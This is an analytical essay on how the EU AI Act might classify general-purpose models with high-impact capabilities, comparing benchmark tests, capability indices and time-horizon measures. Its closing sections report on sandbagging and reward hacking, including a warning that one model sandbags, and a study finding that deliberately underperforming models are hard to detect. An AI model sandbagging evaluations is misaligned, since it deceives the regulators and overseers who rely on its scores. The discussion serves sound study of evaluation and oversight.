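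The Commission presumes that models with high-impact capabilities present systemic risks, but it accepts that there may be exceptions. In paragraph 33 of the guidelines, it writes that such models "typically" present these risks. Recital 111 goes further: such a model "should be considered to present systemic risks". Article 52(2) then allows the provider to show that its model "exceptionally" does not.

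Both sides agree that a capable model without systemic risk should be outside the class, but they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The text favors the Commission's reading. If risk were a separate condition of entry, the legislators would not have needed a procedure for letting capable models out. The example of near-perfect guardrails does not support the opposing view either, because the Commission refuses to count mitigations as a reason for leaving the class.

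It is hard to think of a model that would qualify for the exception, and the Commission gives no example. One candidate is a model that proves theorems as well as any other but cannot answer biology questions or write code. If the comparison uses an average, though, that model would probably not have high-impact capabilities, so it would not need the exception.

The dispute matters less for notification, because Article 52(1) refers to the capability condition and does not mention risk as a further trigger. On the broad reading, a provider would therefore have to notify even if it disputed the risk, and could make that argument in the same filing. The dispute matters more if a provider stays silent and the Commission wants to treat its model as part of the class, because the Commission would then have to establish either capability alone or both capability and risk, depending on the reading.

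### A model eighteen months behind

Take the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose its provider releases it in December 2026, and that it is exactly as good in every subject as the best models of June 2025. Suppose also that another company released an identical model in June 2025 and still sells it. Leaving aside any separate test of risk, the two models come out as follows in December 2026:

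| What the model has to match | New model | Identical model from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The single best model today | Out | Out |
| The top five today | Out | Out |
| The weakest model above 10^25 FLOP | Probably in | Probably in |
| The best models at the time of its own release | Out | In |
| The best models of August 2024 | In | In |
| Today's best in one dangerous field | Out | Out |

The weakest model above the threshold is probably no better than these two, because some companies had already passed 10^25 FLOP well before June 2025. Counting unreleased models would only make today's frontier harder to match.

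If the date of release decides, two identical models get different treatment. That looks unfair to the older model's provider, but it did put a frontier model on the market, and its customers may have built a good deal on it since. (It would have until August 2027 to comply in any case.)

With the line fixed at August 2024, Hacker and colleagues would still ask whether the new model poses significantly more risk than models below that line. It might in cyberattacks or biology, so the provider could not assume that the model was, in effect, too old to be dangerous.

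Under the Commission's approach, the new model is outside the class, so its provider has nothing to notify. That could change if the provider used a little more compute to train the model to find software vulnerabilities as well as today's best models do. Its average score would hardly move, and its status would depend on whether matching the most advanced models in one dangerous field is enough. The Commission could act without resolving that question, because it can also designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones. A model with tens of thousands of business users in the EU could be a candidate even if its abilities only matched those of the most advanced models eighteen months earlier.

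## How would a benchmark test of high-impact capabilities work?

A provider would run its model on a set of benchmarks, combine the scores into one number and compare it with a reference model's. The most detailed plan for this is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the six outside studies in the Joint Research Centre's collection. In its trial run, DeepSeek-V3 passed and Llama 3.1 405B failed, even though Llama took more than ten times as much compute to train.

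The European Commission does not appear to have adopted the plan. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method would count as one of the "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" in Article 51(1)(a).

### Choosing the benchmarks

The study sets five conditions for a benchmark:

- Researchers and companies generally accept it. More than 100 citations would be one sign of that.
- It measures general capabilities, or adds a skill that the rest of the set leaves out.
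- It is not saturated. The study counts a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score.
- All its questions are public, so that providers can test their own models.
- It is cheap. As a rough guide, it should cost no more than $1,000 in model use and take one skilled person no more than three days.

That cost would be negligible for a company that trains models near 10^25 FLOP. The condition about public questions is a bigger problem, because they can end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could also keep some hidden questions of its own.

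The six proposed benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with ten options each instead of the original MMLU's four. GPQA-diamond consists of 198 science questions that can each take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of American competition problems. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* gives the number of these hardest problems as 1,324. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

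The last two benchmarks test models as agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real problems in open-source software. The study would use 50 of the 500 problems to save money. MLE-bench Lite contains 22 machine-learning competitions, in which a model wins a medal if it does well enough against the people who entered.

The study also specifies how to run the tests. On the first four benchmarks, the model sees no worked examples and reasons in writing before it answers. The provider runs MMLU-Pro once and averages three runs of each of the others. For the agent tests, the model gets a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. The regulator could supply the code so that every provider runs the same test.

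### From four scores to one number

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models, using only the first four benchmarks. They combined the scores with principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique for summarising many measurements in a few numbers.

Models that do well on MMLU-Pro usually do well on GPQA too. On a chart with one dot per model and one benchmark on each axis, the dots therefore form a long, narrow cloud that rises from left to right. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that line is a single number that keeps most of the information about how the models differ. With four benchmarks the cloud has four dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

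Before looking for the line, they put the benchmarks on a common scale. They subtract the average of all 33 models on a benchmark from each model's score, then divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores spread. Without this step, the benchmark with the widest spread would dominate.

All of this reduces to one formula, with the benchmark scores written as fractions (76.3% is 0.763):

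score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A score of 0 is the average of the 33 models. When results are put on a common scale, the four benchmarks count almost equally, at 23% to 26% each. A raw point on GPQA adds the most to the score because the models differ least on that benchmark. The published weights imply a standard deviation of about 15 points on GPQA, compared with 24 on HumanEval.

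DeepSeek-V3 scored 55.1% on GPQA-diamond, 76.3% on MMLU-Pro, 66.2% on MATH-level-5 and 88.4% on HumanEval:

3.27 × 0.551 + 2.60 × 0.763 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

With unrounded weights, the result is 1.83. The reference model in the example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gets 0.99 from scores of 43.9%, 73.5%, 47.6% and 90.2%. V3 is therefore well above the test's threshold, and nearly all of its lead comes from mathematics and science.

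A regulator could do without the statistics. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simpler version in which each benchmark counts for about a quarter of the score, or the regulator chooses the weights. On their data, a plain average of the four percentages (71.5 for V3, 63.8 for GPT-4o) puts the same nine models at or above the line, and it would be much easier to explain to a court.

To spare weak models the full set of tests, the study adds a filter:

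1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, it does not count as having high-impact capabilities and the provider can stop.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The cut-offs are 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and compares the combined score with the reference model's.

The percentages are illustrative. On the study's data, the first step removes 19 of the 33 models, and all nine at or above the GPT-4o line pass every cut-off. The wording of the second step leaves unclear whether a model has to miss one cut-off or both. Llama 3.1 405B missed the first with 35.9% and just cleared the second with 45.2%. The ambiguity did not affect the outcome, since the model's combined score is below GPT-4o's, but a legal text would need clearer wording.

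### Where the test and the compute threshold disagree

The compute behind some of these models is public, or can be estimated with the rule of thumb. V3's main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on about 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's technical report gives 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

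Mistral has not published how many tokens it used to train Mistral Large. The model has 123 billion parameters, so it would have crossed the threshold after about 13.6 trillion tokens. The other three models were trained on more than that, so Mistral Large is probably above the threshold too.

| Model | Combined score | Training compute (FLOP) | At or above GPT-4o (0.99)? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
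| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 7.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 0.94 | Not published | No | Probably |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

If the guess about Mistral is right, the two tests give opposite results for all four models. Had the benchmark test been the official one, Meta could have used Llama's score to argue that its model did not have high-impact capabilities, although the law presumed that it did. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models would have had high-impact capabilities without being presumed to have them, and on the broad reading of Article 52(1), both companies would have had to notify the Commission.

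Compute is still a fair guide to capability over the whole range of models. Most of the models near the bottom of the study's ranking are small, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. But compute is a much worse guide close to the threshold, where the law relies on it most.

### How stable is the result?

The first principal component captured 69% of the variance (the differences between the models across all four benchmarks). That figure would be around 25% if the benchmarks had nothing in common, so they do seem to share something like general capability that a single number could measure. The second component captured 18% and the third 6%. A single number therefore leaves out almost a third of the differences, including any unusual strength in one subject.

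Hobbhahn and colleagues then altered the data to see how much the ranking changed. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models (528 pairs for 33 models). Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points to the scores reversed 23 pairs. Dropping any one benchmark reversed 18 to 23 pairs, and dropping two reversed 31 to 53. Removing 20 of the models before fitting the formula made almost no difference. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

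That conclusion holds for the ranking as a whole, but a provider cares only about how its own model compares with the reference model. Most of the 528 pairs are far apart and would keep their order under almost any method, but small changes to the formula can move a model that scores close to the reference model into or out of the class. Dropping HumanEval and keeping the other weights puts Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o by 0.02, so it enters the class. Dropping the mathematics test instead puts Qwen2.5-72B behind GPT-4o, so it leaves the class.

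Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their example as a proof of concept with many known failures, and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous. They filled in a few missing scores statistically. DeepSeek-R1 finished third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering, and Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, supposedly beat o1-preview at mathematics. Such scores also affect the weights, because the formula uses the averages and spreads of all 33 models' scores.

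### Which model sets the line?

The formula works with any reference model, and the choice of reference largely determines which models qualify. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.78, six qualify, including V3, which does so narrowly. With o1-preview, at 2.79, only o1-preview and o3-mini qualify.

Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk. They arbitrarily picked GPT-4o for February 2025, and write that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July. The regulator should place the line between the weakest model it considers one of the most advanced and the strongest model it does not. It still has to decide first how many models count as "the most advanced".

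A reference model also goes out of date quickly. By September 2026, 87 of the 138 entries in *GPQA Diamond*, a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, were ahead of o1. One was Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 88.9% against o1's 73.2% and also narrowly beats o1 in Vals AI's *MMLU Pro*. If "27B" means 27 billion parameters, this model would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. A regulator still using o1 as its reference would probably now be asking for notifications of models that are far below the compute threshold and well behind the frontier.

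The regulator also has to name an exact model version. According to Vals AI, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.3% on GPQA-diamond and the November version scored 53.8%. At 3.27 per unit, that difference moves the line by about 0.12, which equals Qwen2.5-72B's lead over GPT-4o.

### Which benchmarks still separate the leading models?

Most of the six have little left to offer at the frontier:

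| Benchmark | Best published scores | Does it still separate the leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 92.4%, 91.6%, 91.5% (September 2026) | Barely |
| GPQA-diamond | 95.5%, 95.2%, 94.7% (September 2026) | Hardly at all |
| MATH-level-5 | 96.4%, 96.2%, 96.0% on MATH 500, a broader selection from the same collection (January 2026) | Probably not |
| HumanEval | 97.0% in the study's own trial (February 2025) | No |
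| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (February 2026) | Unreliably |
| MLE-bench Lite | 80.3% (February 2026) | Yes, with flaws |

Vals AI has stopped running the first two on new models because it considers them saturated, and it did the same with the test in its *MATH 500*. The study's rule counts a test as saturated only if the best three models score within one point of the ceiling. None of the three tests meets that rule, because their top scores are 3 to 8 points below 100%.

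Some questions have wrong or disputed answers, so the practical ceiling is lower than 100%. The study lets the regulator set the ceiling lower to reflect this. If the regulator uses the best score so far on each test as the ceiling, the top three scores are within one point of it on all three tests, so all three tests count as saturated.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a more statistical measure of saturation. It divides the gap between the best model and the fifth-best by the uncertainty in that gap to get R, then defines a saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

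On Vals AI's figures, the index is about 0.97 for GPQA-diamond and 0.72 for MMLU-Pro. But these results depend heavily on treating a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n, which Akhtar and colleagues do to stop the size of a test from dominating the index. The 12,000 or so questions in MMLU-Pro therefore count as about 110. With all the questions counted, GPQA-diamond drops to 0.64 and MMLU-Pro to almost zero. MMLU-Pro can therefore probably still detect small differences between the leading models, although a gap of one or two points may reflect its remaining faulty questions more than the models' abilities.

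SWE-bench Verified has a different flaw. OpenAI, which helped create it, examined 138 problems that its models often failed to solve and found that the automatic tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved everything correctly could still fail 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's material had leaked into training data.

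The tests can also be too lenient. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, paid four people who maintain software used in the benchmark to review solutions that had passed. The reviewers would have rejected many of them, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program. The review covered three of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

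MLE-bench Lite has the most room left. The best score without known leaks is 80.3%, according to the leaderboard of *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). The record is 90.9%, but that entry used leaked answers. Five of the benchmark's 22 competitions have known faults, including one in which a data field gives away the outcome and three in which almost everybody gets nearly the same score. The results also depend on the agent software around the model, which is a serious drawback for a law that classifies models. GPT-4o won medals in 18.6% of the competitions with one such program and 4.5% with another.

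However, a test for high-impact capabilities only has to separate models just above the threshold score from those just below it, not rank the leading models. If the reference model set the threshold at 70% on GPQA-diamond, the test would still work well no matter how many models had reached 95%. Saturation becomes a problem when the threshold is close to the benchmark's ceiling, and a standard based on the most advanced models tends to put it there.

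### What would an update require now?

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the line and the testing instructions every six months. They published the study in October 2025, so two revisions would have been due by now.

The test would have to drop HumanEval and probably MATH-level-5. SWE-bench Verified needs to be repaired or replaced. GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro could remain only as a filter, with much higher cut-offs. Of Vals AI's 138 entries on each test, eight are below 65% on MMLU-Pro and seven below 40% on GPQA-diamond, so the old filter would let nearly every current model through.

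This much replacement is about what one should expect. Epoch AI writes in its notes on interpreting its capabilities index that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. At that rate, a set of six loses one to three benchmarks every six months.

Akhtar and colleagues found some evidence on how to make replacement benchmarks last longer. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, which is a reason not to cut SWE-bench Verified to 50 problems. Benchmarks written by experts also held up better than crowdsourced ones. Hidden questions made no clear difference, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks had them. They may still be worth having because they make it harder to train on the answers.

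Every replacement also creates work, because the formula needs scores from many models on every benchmark. Somebody has to run the older models on each new test, including models that their companies may have withdrawn. The new formula also has a different scale, because 0 is the average of a different group of models. A provider could not compare its model's score of 1.2 in January with a threshold of 1.5 in July. EvalEval Coalition (2026), a presentation of the saturation study, names Article 51 as a use of benchmarks and notes that regulation needs stable measuring tools.

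### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids much of this work, because models do not all have to take the same tests. It borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them as follows:

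expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. The ARC-AGI benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so the expected score is about 25% for a model at 140 and 72% for one at 150. WeirdML is equally difficult, but its slope is only 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

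Epoch AI's software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch AI can add a harder one and still compare new results with older ones. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and puts the number of models with scores at 264, up from 38 benchmarks and 179 models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the method.

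A regulator could use the index to define a line that moves by itself, for example 14 points below the best model. From September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the best score rose by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the class would contain models up to about a year behind. With Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174, the line would now be at 160. (That record suggests a faster pace recently, nearer 18 points a year since the first reasoning model's 137. A gap of 14 points would then be only about nine months.)

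The index may not include a particular model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. In a discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff write that they prioritize frontier models, so their coverage of smaller ones is spottier. Epoch AI also includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. But the provider could run the missing tests itself, and the code that calculates the index is public.

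The index also shares the Hobbhahn proposal's main limitation of reducing each model to one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a test with images, while some Google models showed the opposite pattern. A LessWrong post, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, rates each model on four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

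Independence could be an issue too. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index and that some Google DeepMind staff helped write it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index itself, but a regulator would probably still want to run its own copy before using the results to decide what Google has to do.

### Measuring what each question demands

In the annotated demand levels (ADeLe) method, annotators rate how much each question demands of various abilities, on scales where 0 means no demand. The annotator is usually a language model with detailed instructions. The evaluator then checks how often a model succeeds at each level. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly at level 2 of quantitative reasoning, 70% at level 3 and 30% at level 4. Its success rate passes through 50% halfway between levels 3 and 4, so its quantitative reasoning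 ability is about 3.5.

Unlike a score from principal component analysis, a level describes the task, so it stays the same when better models come out or when the evaluator changes the comparison group. It also shows where a model is weak, which a combined score hides.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, uses ADeLe to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. It reduces 14 abilities from psychological theories of intelligence to four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. It compares a model's performance in each domain with that of people, then combines the domains into one measure of generality.

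The method of combining the levels matters a great deal. A model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has an ordinary average of 4. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the levels and takes the fourth root, is about 3.3. Its harmonic mean, which penalises low values most, is 2.5. If the cutoff were 3, the model would exceed it on the first two measures but not on the third. Burden and colleagues examine all three and do not recommend one, or any particular cutoff, because they think such choices depend on the context and need regular revision.

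A regulator could adapt this framework, which was not designed to find high-impact capabilities, by comparing a model's levels with those of a reference model in each domain. This would make explicit whether the model must match the reference model on every ability or only on average. It would not cover the possibility that leading in one dangerous field is enough to qualify, because skill in a field such as virology is not one of the four domains. The scales would also need questions hard enough for the best models, so saturation could return in another form.

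### Measuring how long a task takes

METR's time horizon expresses a model's capability in human working time. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

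The result agrees quite well with broader measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line between its capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that METR had tested, and used the rest as a check. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons. GPQA-diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the typical single benchmark for 62%. The fitted line is

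time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

On this scale, which differs from that of the published index, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77, o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The corresponding time horizons are about 7 minutes, 46 minutes and 3 hours. These are estimates from the line, not METR's own measurements. Using o1 instead of GPT-4o as the reference model would raise the required time horizon from about 7 minutes to about 46 minutes.

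A time horizon is therefore the easiest of these measures to explain to non-specialists, and "a working day" would make a clearer legal line than a score of 0.99. But it is also the hardest to produce, because somebody has to pay skilled people to do the long tasks first, and the tasks have to get longer as models improve. A provider could not run the test in three days from a public list of questions.

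The time-horizon measure's focus on software also fits poorly with a law about general-purpose models. A model that is excellent at programming but weak at most other tasks could have a longer time horizon than a better all-round model. The focus on software might be useful if the Commission decided that matching the frontier in cyberattacks was enough to count as high-impact capabilities. To measure overall capability, a regulator would probably do better with a broad index, and could use time horizons to check that the threshold score on that index corresponds to work it cares about.

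## How far can a provider's own test results be trusted?

A provider's own results can show that a model is well above or well below the line for high-impact capabilities. They are much less reliable close to the line, where chance can decide the outcome and the provider gains most from a low score. Honest mistakes and bad faith can produce the same numbers, though they call for different remedies.

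### A strong model that came third from last

In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 got a combined score of −2.66, below the 0.99 of GPT-4o, the reference model. It answered 7.1% of the science questions in GPQA-diamond correctly, whereas DeepSeek had reported 71.5%.

Guessing every answer would score about 25%. R1, a reasoning model, scored lower because it writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and it got no credit for questions where it reached the token limit first.

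R1 would have ranked fourth of the 33 models instead of thirty-first if it had scored the 71.5% that DeepSeek reported on GPQA-diamond and merely matched V3, the model DeepSeek built it from, on the other three benchmarks. Its combined score would have been about 2.3.

The failure was in elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that their table contains other such failures. The result for Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, looks like one. The model solved 80.5% of the programming tasks but correctly answered only 3 of the 198 questions (1.5%) on GPQA-diamond.

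These two results are easy to spot because they are absurd. If the token limit had cut off only one answer in ten, a model that should score 60% would have scored 54%, which would not have looked odd. On GPQA-diamond, those 6 points correspond to 0.20 on the combined scale, enough to move a model across the line.

The proposal's filter would also have hidden the mistake, because R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, below the 65% cut-off, and its provider could have stopped testing after that first benchmark.

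### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on one setup and 70.3% on another. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

The two setups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, has a standard harness that gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

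OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the test setup. With the standard harness, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game afresh. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, it lost the oldest moves too. When OpenAI switched on two features it uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

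When models are tested as agents, the setup can change which one scores higher. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with an adapted harness, and GPT-6.2 at 100%. This is a counterexample to Hobbhahn and colleagues' argument that a regulator does not need the best possible setup because it only has to find relative differences between models.

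Published scores can therefore mislead a provider that looks up its competitors' results. The same results page shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.8% in July 2026 to 99.95% in September, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made the same point about OpenAI's launch claims. A provider that tested its own model on the standard harness and compared the result with 99.95% would greatly overestimate how far behind it was.

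A full description of a test includes the model's reasoning effort as well as the harness, because both can change the score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting.

### How much is chance?

Suppose the provider gets all the settings right. A test is still a sample of questions, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a score p on n questions, it is

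standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.25/198) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. The benchmark's weight in the combined score is 3.27, so an error of that size shifts the combined score by 3.27 × 0.036 ≈ 0.12.

That is the whole of Qwen2.5-72B's lead over GPT-4o. Seven more wrong answers on GPQA-diamond would have wiped it out.

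The other three benchmarks add errors of about 0.06 (HumanEval, which has 164 tasks), 0.03 (MATH-level-5) and 0.01 (MMLU-Pro). Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.13. If Qwen's true score is 1.11 and the line is exact, its measured score would still fall on the wrong side of the line about one time in five.

A regulator that wanted 95% confidence in a result would need a margin of about 0.22. Three of the other 32 models in the trial are within that margin of GPT-4o.

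A language model's output is partly random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging repeated runs evens out this variation but doesn't change which questions are on the test. The proposal calls for the average of three runs on most benchmarks, although the GPQA-diamond scores in the trial seem to come from single runs, since nearly all of them correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 198.

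Take a model that always gets 35% of the questions right, always gets 35% wrong and has an even chance on the remaining 30%. Its standard error is 3.6 points for one run and 3.2 for the average of three. With any number of runs it never falls below 3.0, and only more questions would reduce it further. (If the law defined capability as the score on exactly these 198 questions, only the randomness in the answers would matter, and three runs would bring the error down to 1.1 points. But the Act is about what a model can do, not about 198 questions.)

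Some of the remaining error cancels when the provider's model and the reference model answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. Repeating the test makes the result more precise, but it doesn't correct errors caused by a token limit that is too low or a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

### Questions the model has already seen

Benchmark questions end up on websites, in papers and in code repositories, and developers collect training data from all of these. If test questions leak into a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

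If a model can really solve 60% of the questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, its score will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

The extra 8 points on GPQA-diamond add 0.26 to the combined score, about twice the standard error. Rerunning the test gives the same inflated result.

Contamination can lead an honest provider to notify the Commission unnecessarily. It can also lead to a missed notification if the reference model is the contaminated one, because the score that triggers notification is then too high and an equally capable model with clean training data falls below it. A provider may not know that its model is contaminated, especially if it distilled the model from a teacher model trained on the test, since the teacher's output may include some of the questions.

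The proposal requires public questions, which makes leaks more likely. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers to train actively on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, but that rule does not cover accidental leaks. The hidden questions they suggest would be a better defence. According to Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), AI Luminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, already mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming.

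A lower score on hidden questions than on public ones is a warning sign, but not proof. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% in ARC Prize's official results, but the public games may be easier.

### Why would a provider want a low score?

Companies normally want their models to score as high as possible, but a provider whose model is just above the line could avoid the stricter class by scoring a few points lower. That class brings what Vanschoren calls "substantial economic and operational consequences", and an overly broad classification could burden small companies disproportionately.

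A provider could understate its model's capabilities in two ways. It could change the model to do worse on the tests, which is deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. Or it could test the unchanged model in a way that fails to bring out its full capabilities, which is called weak elicitation.

A provider can make its model less capable without cheating. If it removes an ability and customers get the model without it, the model does fall short of the frontier, and there is less reason to apply the stricter duties. The provider is being deceptive if the model appears in testing to lack an ability that is still available to customers or easy to restore.

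A model may also underperform without its provider intending it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra about "various forms of reward hacking and sandbagging". Reward hacking means earning a high grade without doing what the user wanted, and sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. If a model sandbags, its provider could file a result in good faith that understates what the model can do.

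### Do the safeguards work?

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest four safeguards against a provider that wants a low score: fixed procedures, reputation, detection through whistleblowers or statistics, and a rule that the regulator's own result takes precedence.

Fixed procedures work best for question-and-answer tests. If the regulator prescribes the prompt, the number of runs and the scoring software, a provider has little room to deliberately test badly. Tests of agents leave more room, according to the proposal itself, because the results depend so much on the software around the model.

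A fixed procedure can also be wrong for a particular model. A prescribed token limit that suited GPT-4o could have severely lowered R1's score, giving every provider of a reasoning model an official justification for a low result. Some flexibility is necessary, and ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet suggests a limit in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark.

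That rule stops providers from inflating their scores, but a provider that wants a low score would leave the helpful settings off. A regulator would therefore have to require them, for example by telling providers to test with the settings they use in their own products. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models evaluate them with such settings, so it would be hard for a provider to claim that it did not know about these settings.

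The risk of making its product look bad does little to stop a provider from filing a low score if it can publish a higher one, and notifications to the Commission are confidential. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% and 70.3% are both correct, so a company in that position could advertise the 100% and file the 70.3% without lying. Reputation would deter this only if the filed score became public, or if the Commission compared it with the company's marketing and asked about the difference.

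Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate underperformance, because someone has to change the model and colleagues may notice. They are less useful against weak elicitation, which may only involve a team not trying very hard to draw out the model's capabilities. In a company with ten employees, a whistleblower may also be easy to identify because few people know about the problem.

Statistical analysis may not reliably detect deliberately low scores. In December 2025, researchers led by the UK's AI Security Institute published an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of which scored below their real ability, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Extra training brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that the first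 score was deliberately low.

The last reply is probably the best. If the regulator gets substantially better results using the methods the provider says it used, Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's result take precedence. The Commission can demand access to a model and test it, and it can correct a score without proving anyone's intent. Chance would rarely plausibly explain a large gap. In the earlier example with three kinds of question, two honestly reported averages of three runs each on the same test would typically differ by only about 1.6 points, so a gap of 10 would need another explanation.

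The rule's weakness is the phrase "the same methods". A regulator that repeats a badly designed test will get the same low score as the provider. It will catch a provider that misreports its results or methods, but not one that accurately describes a poor setup. To catch a poor setup, the regulator has to be free to use better methods and to rely on its own results over the provider's.

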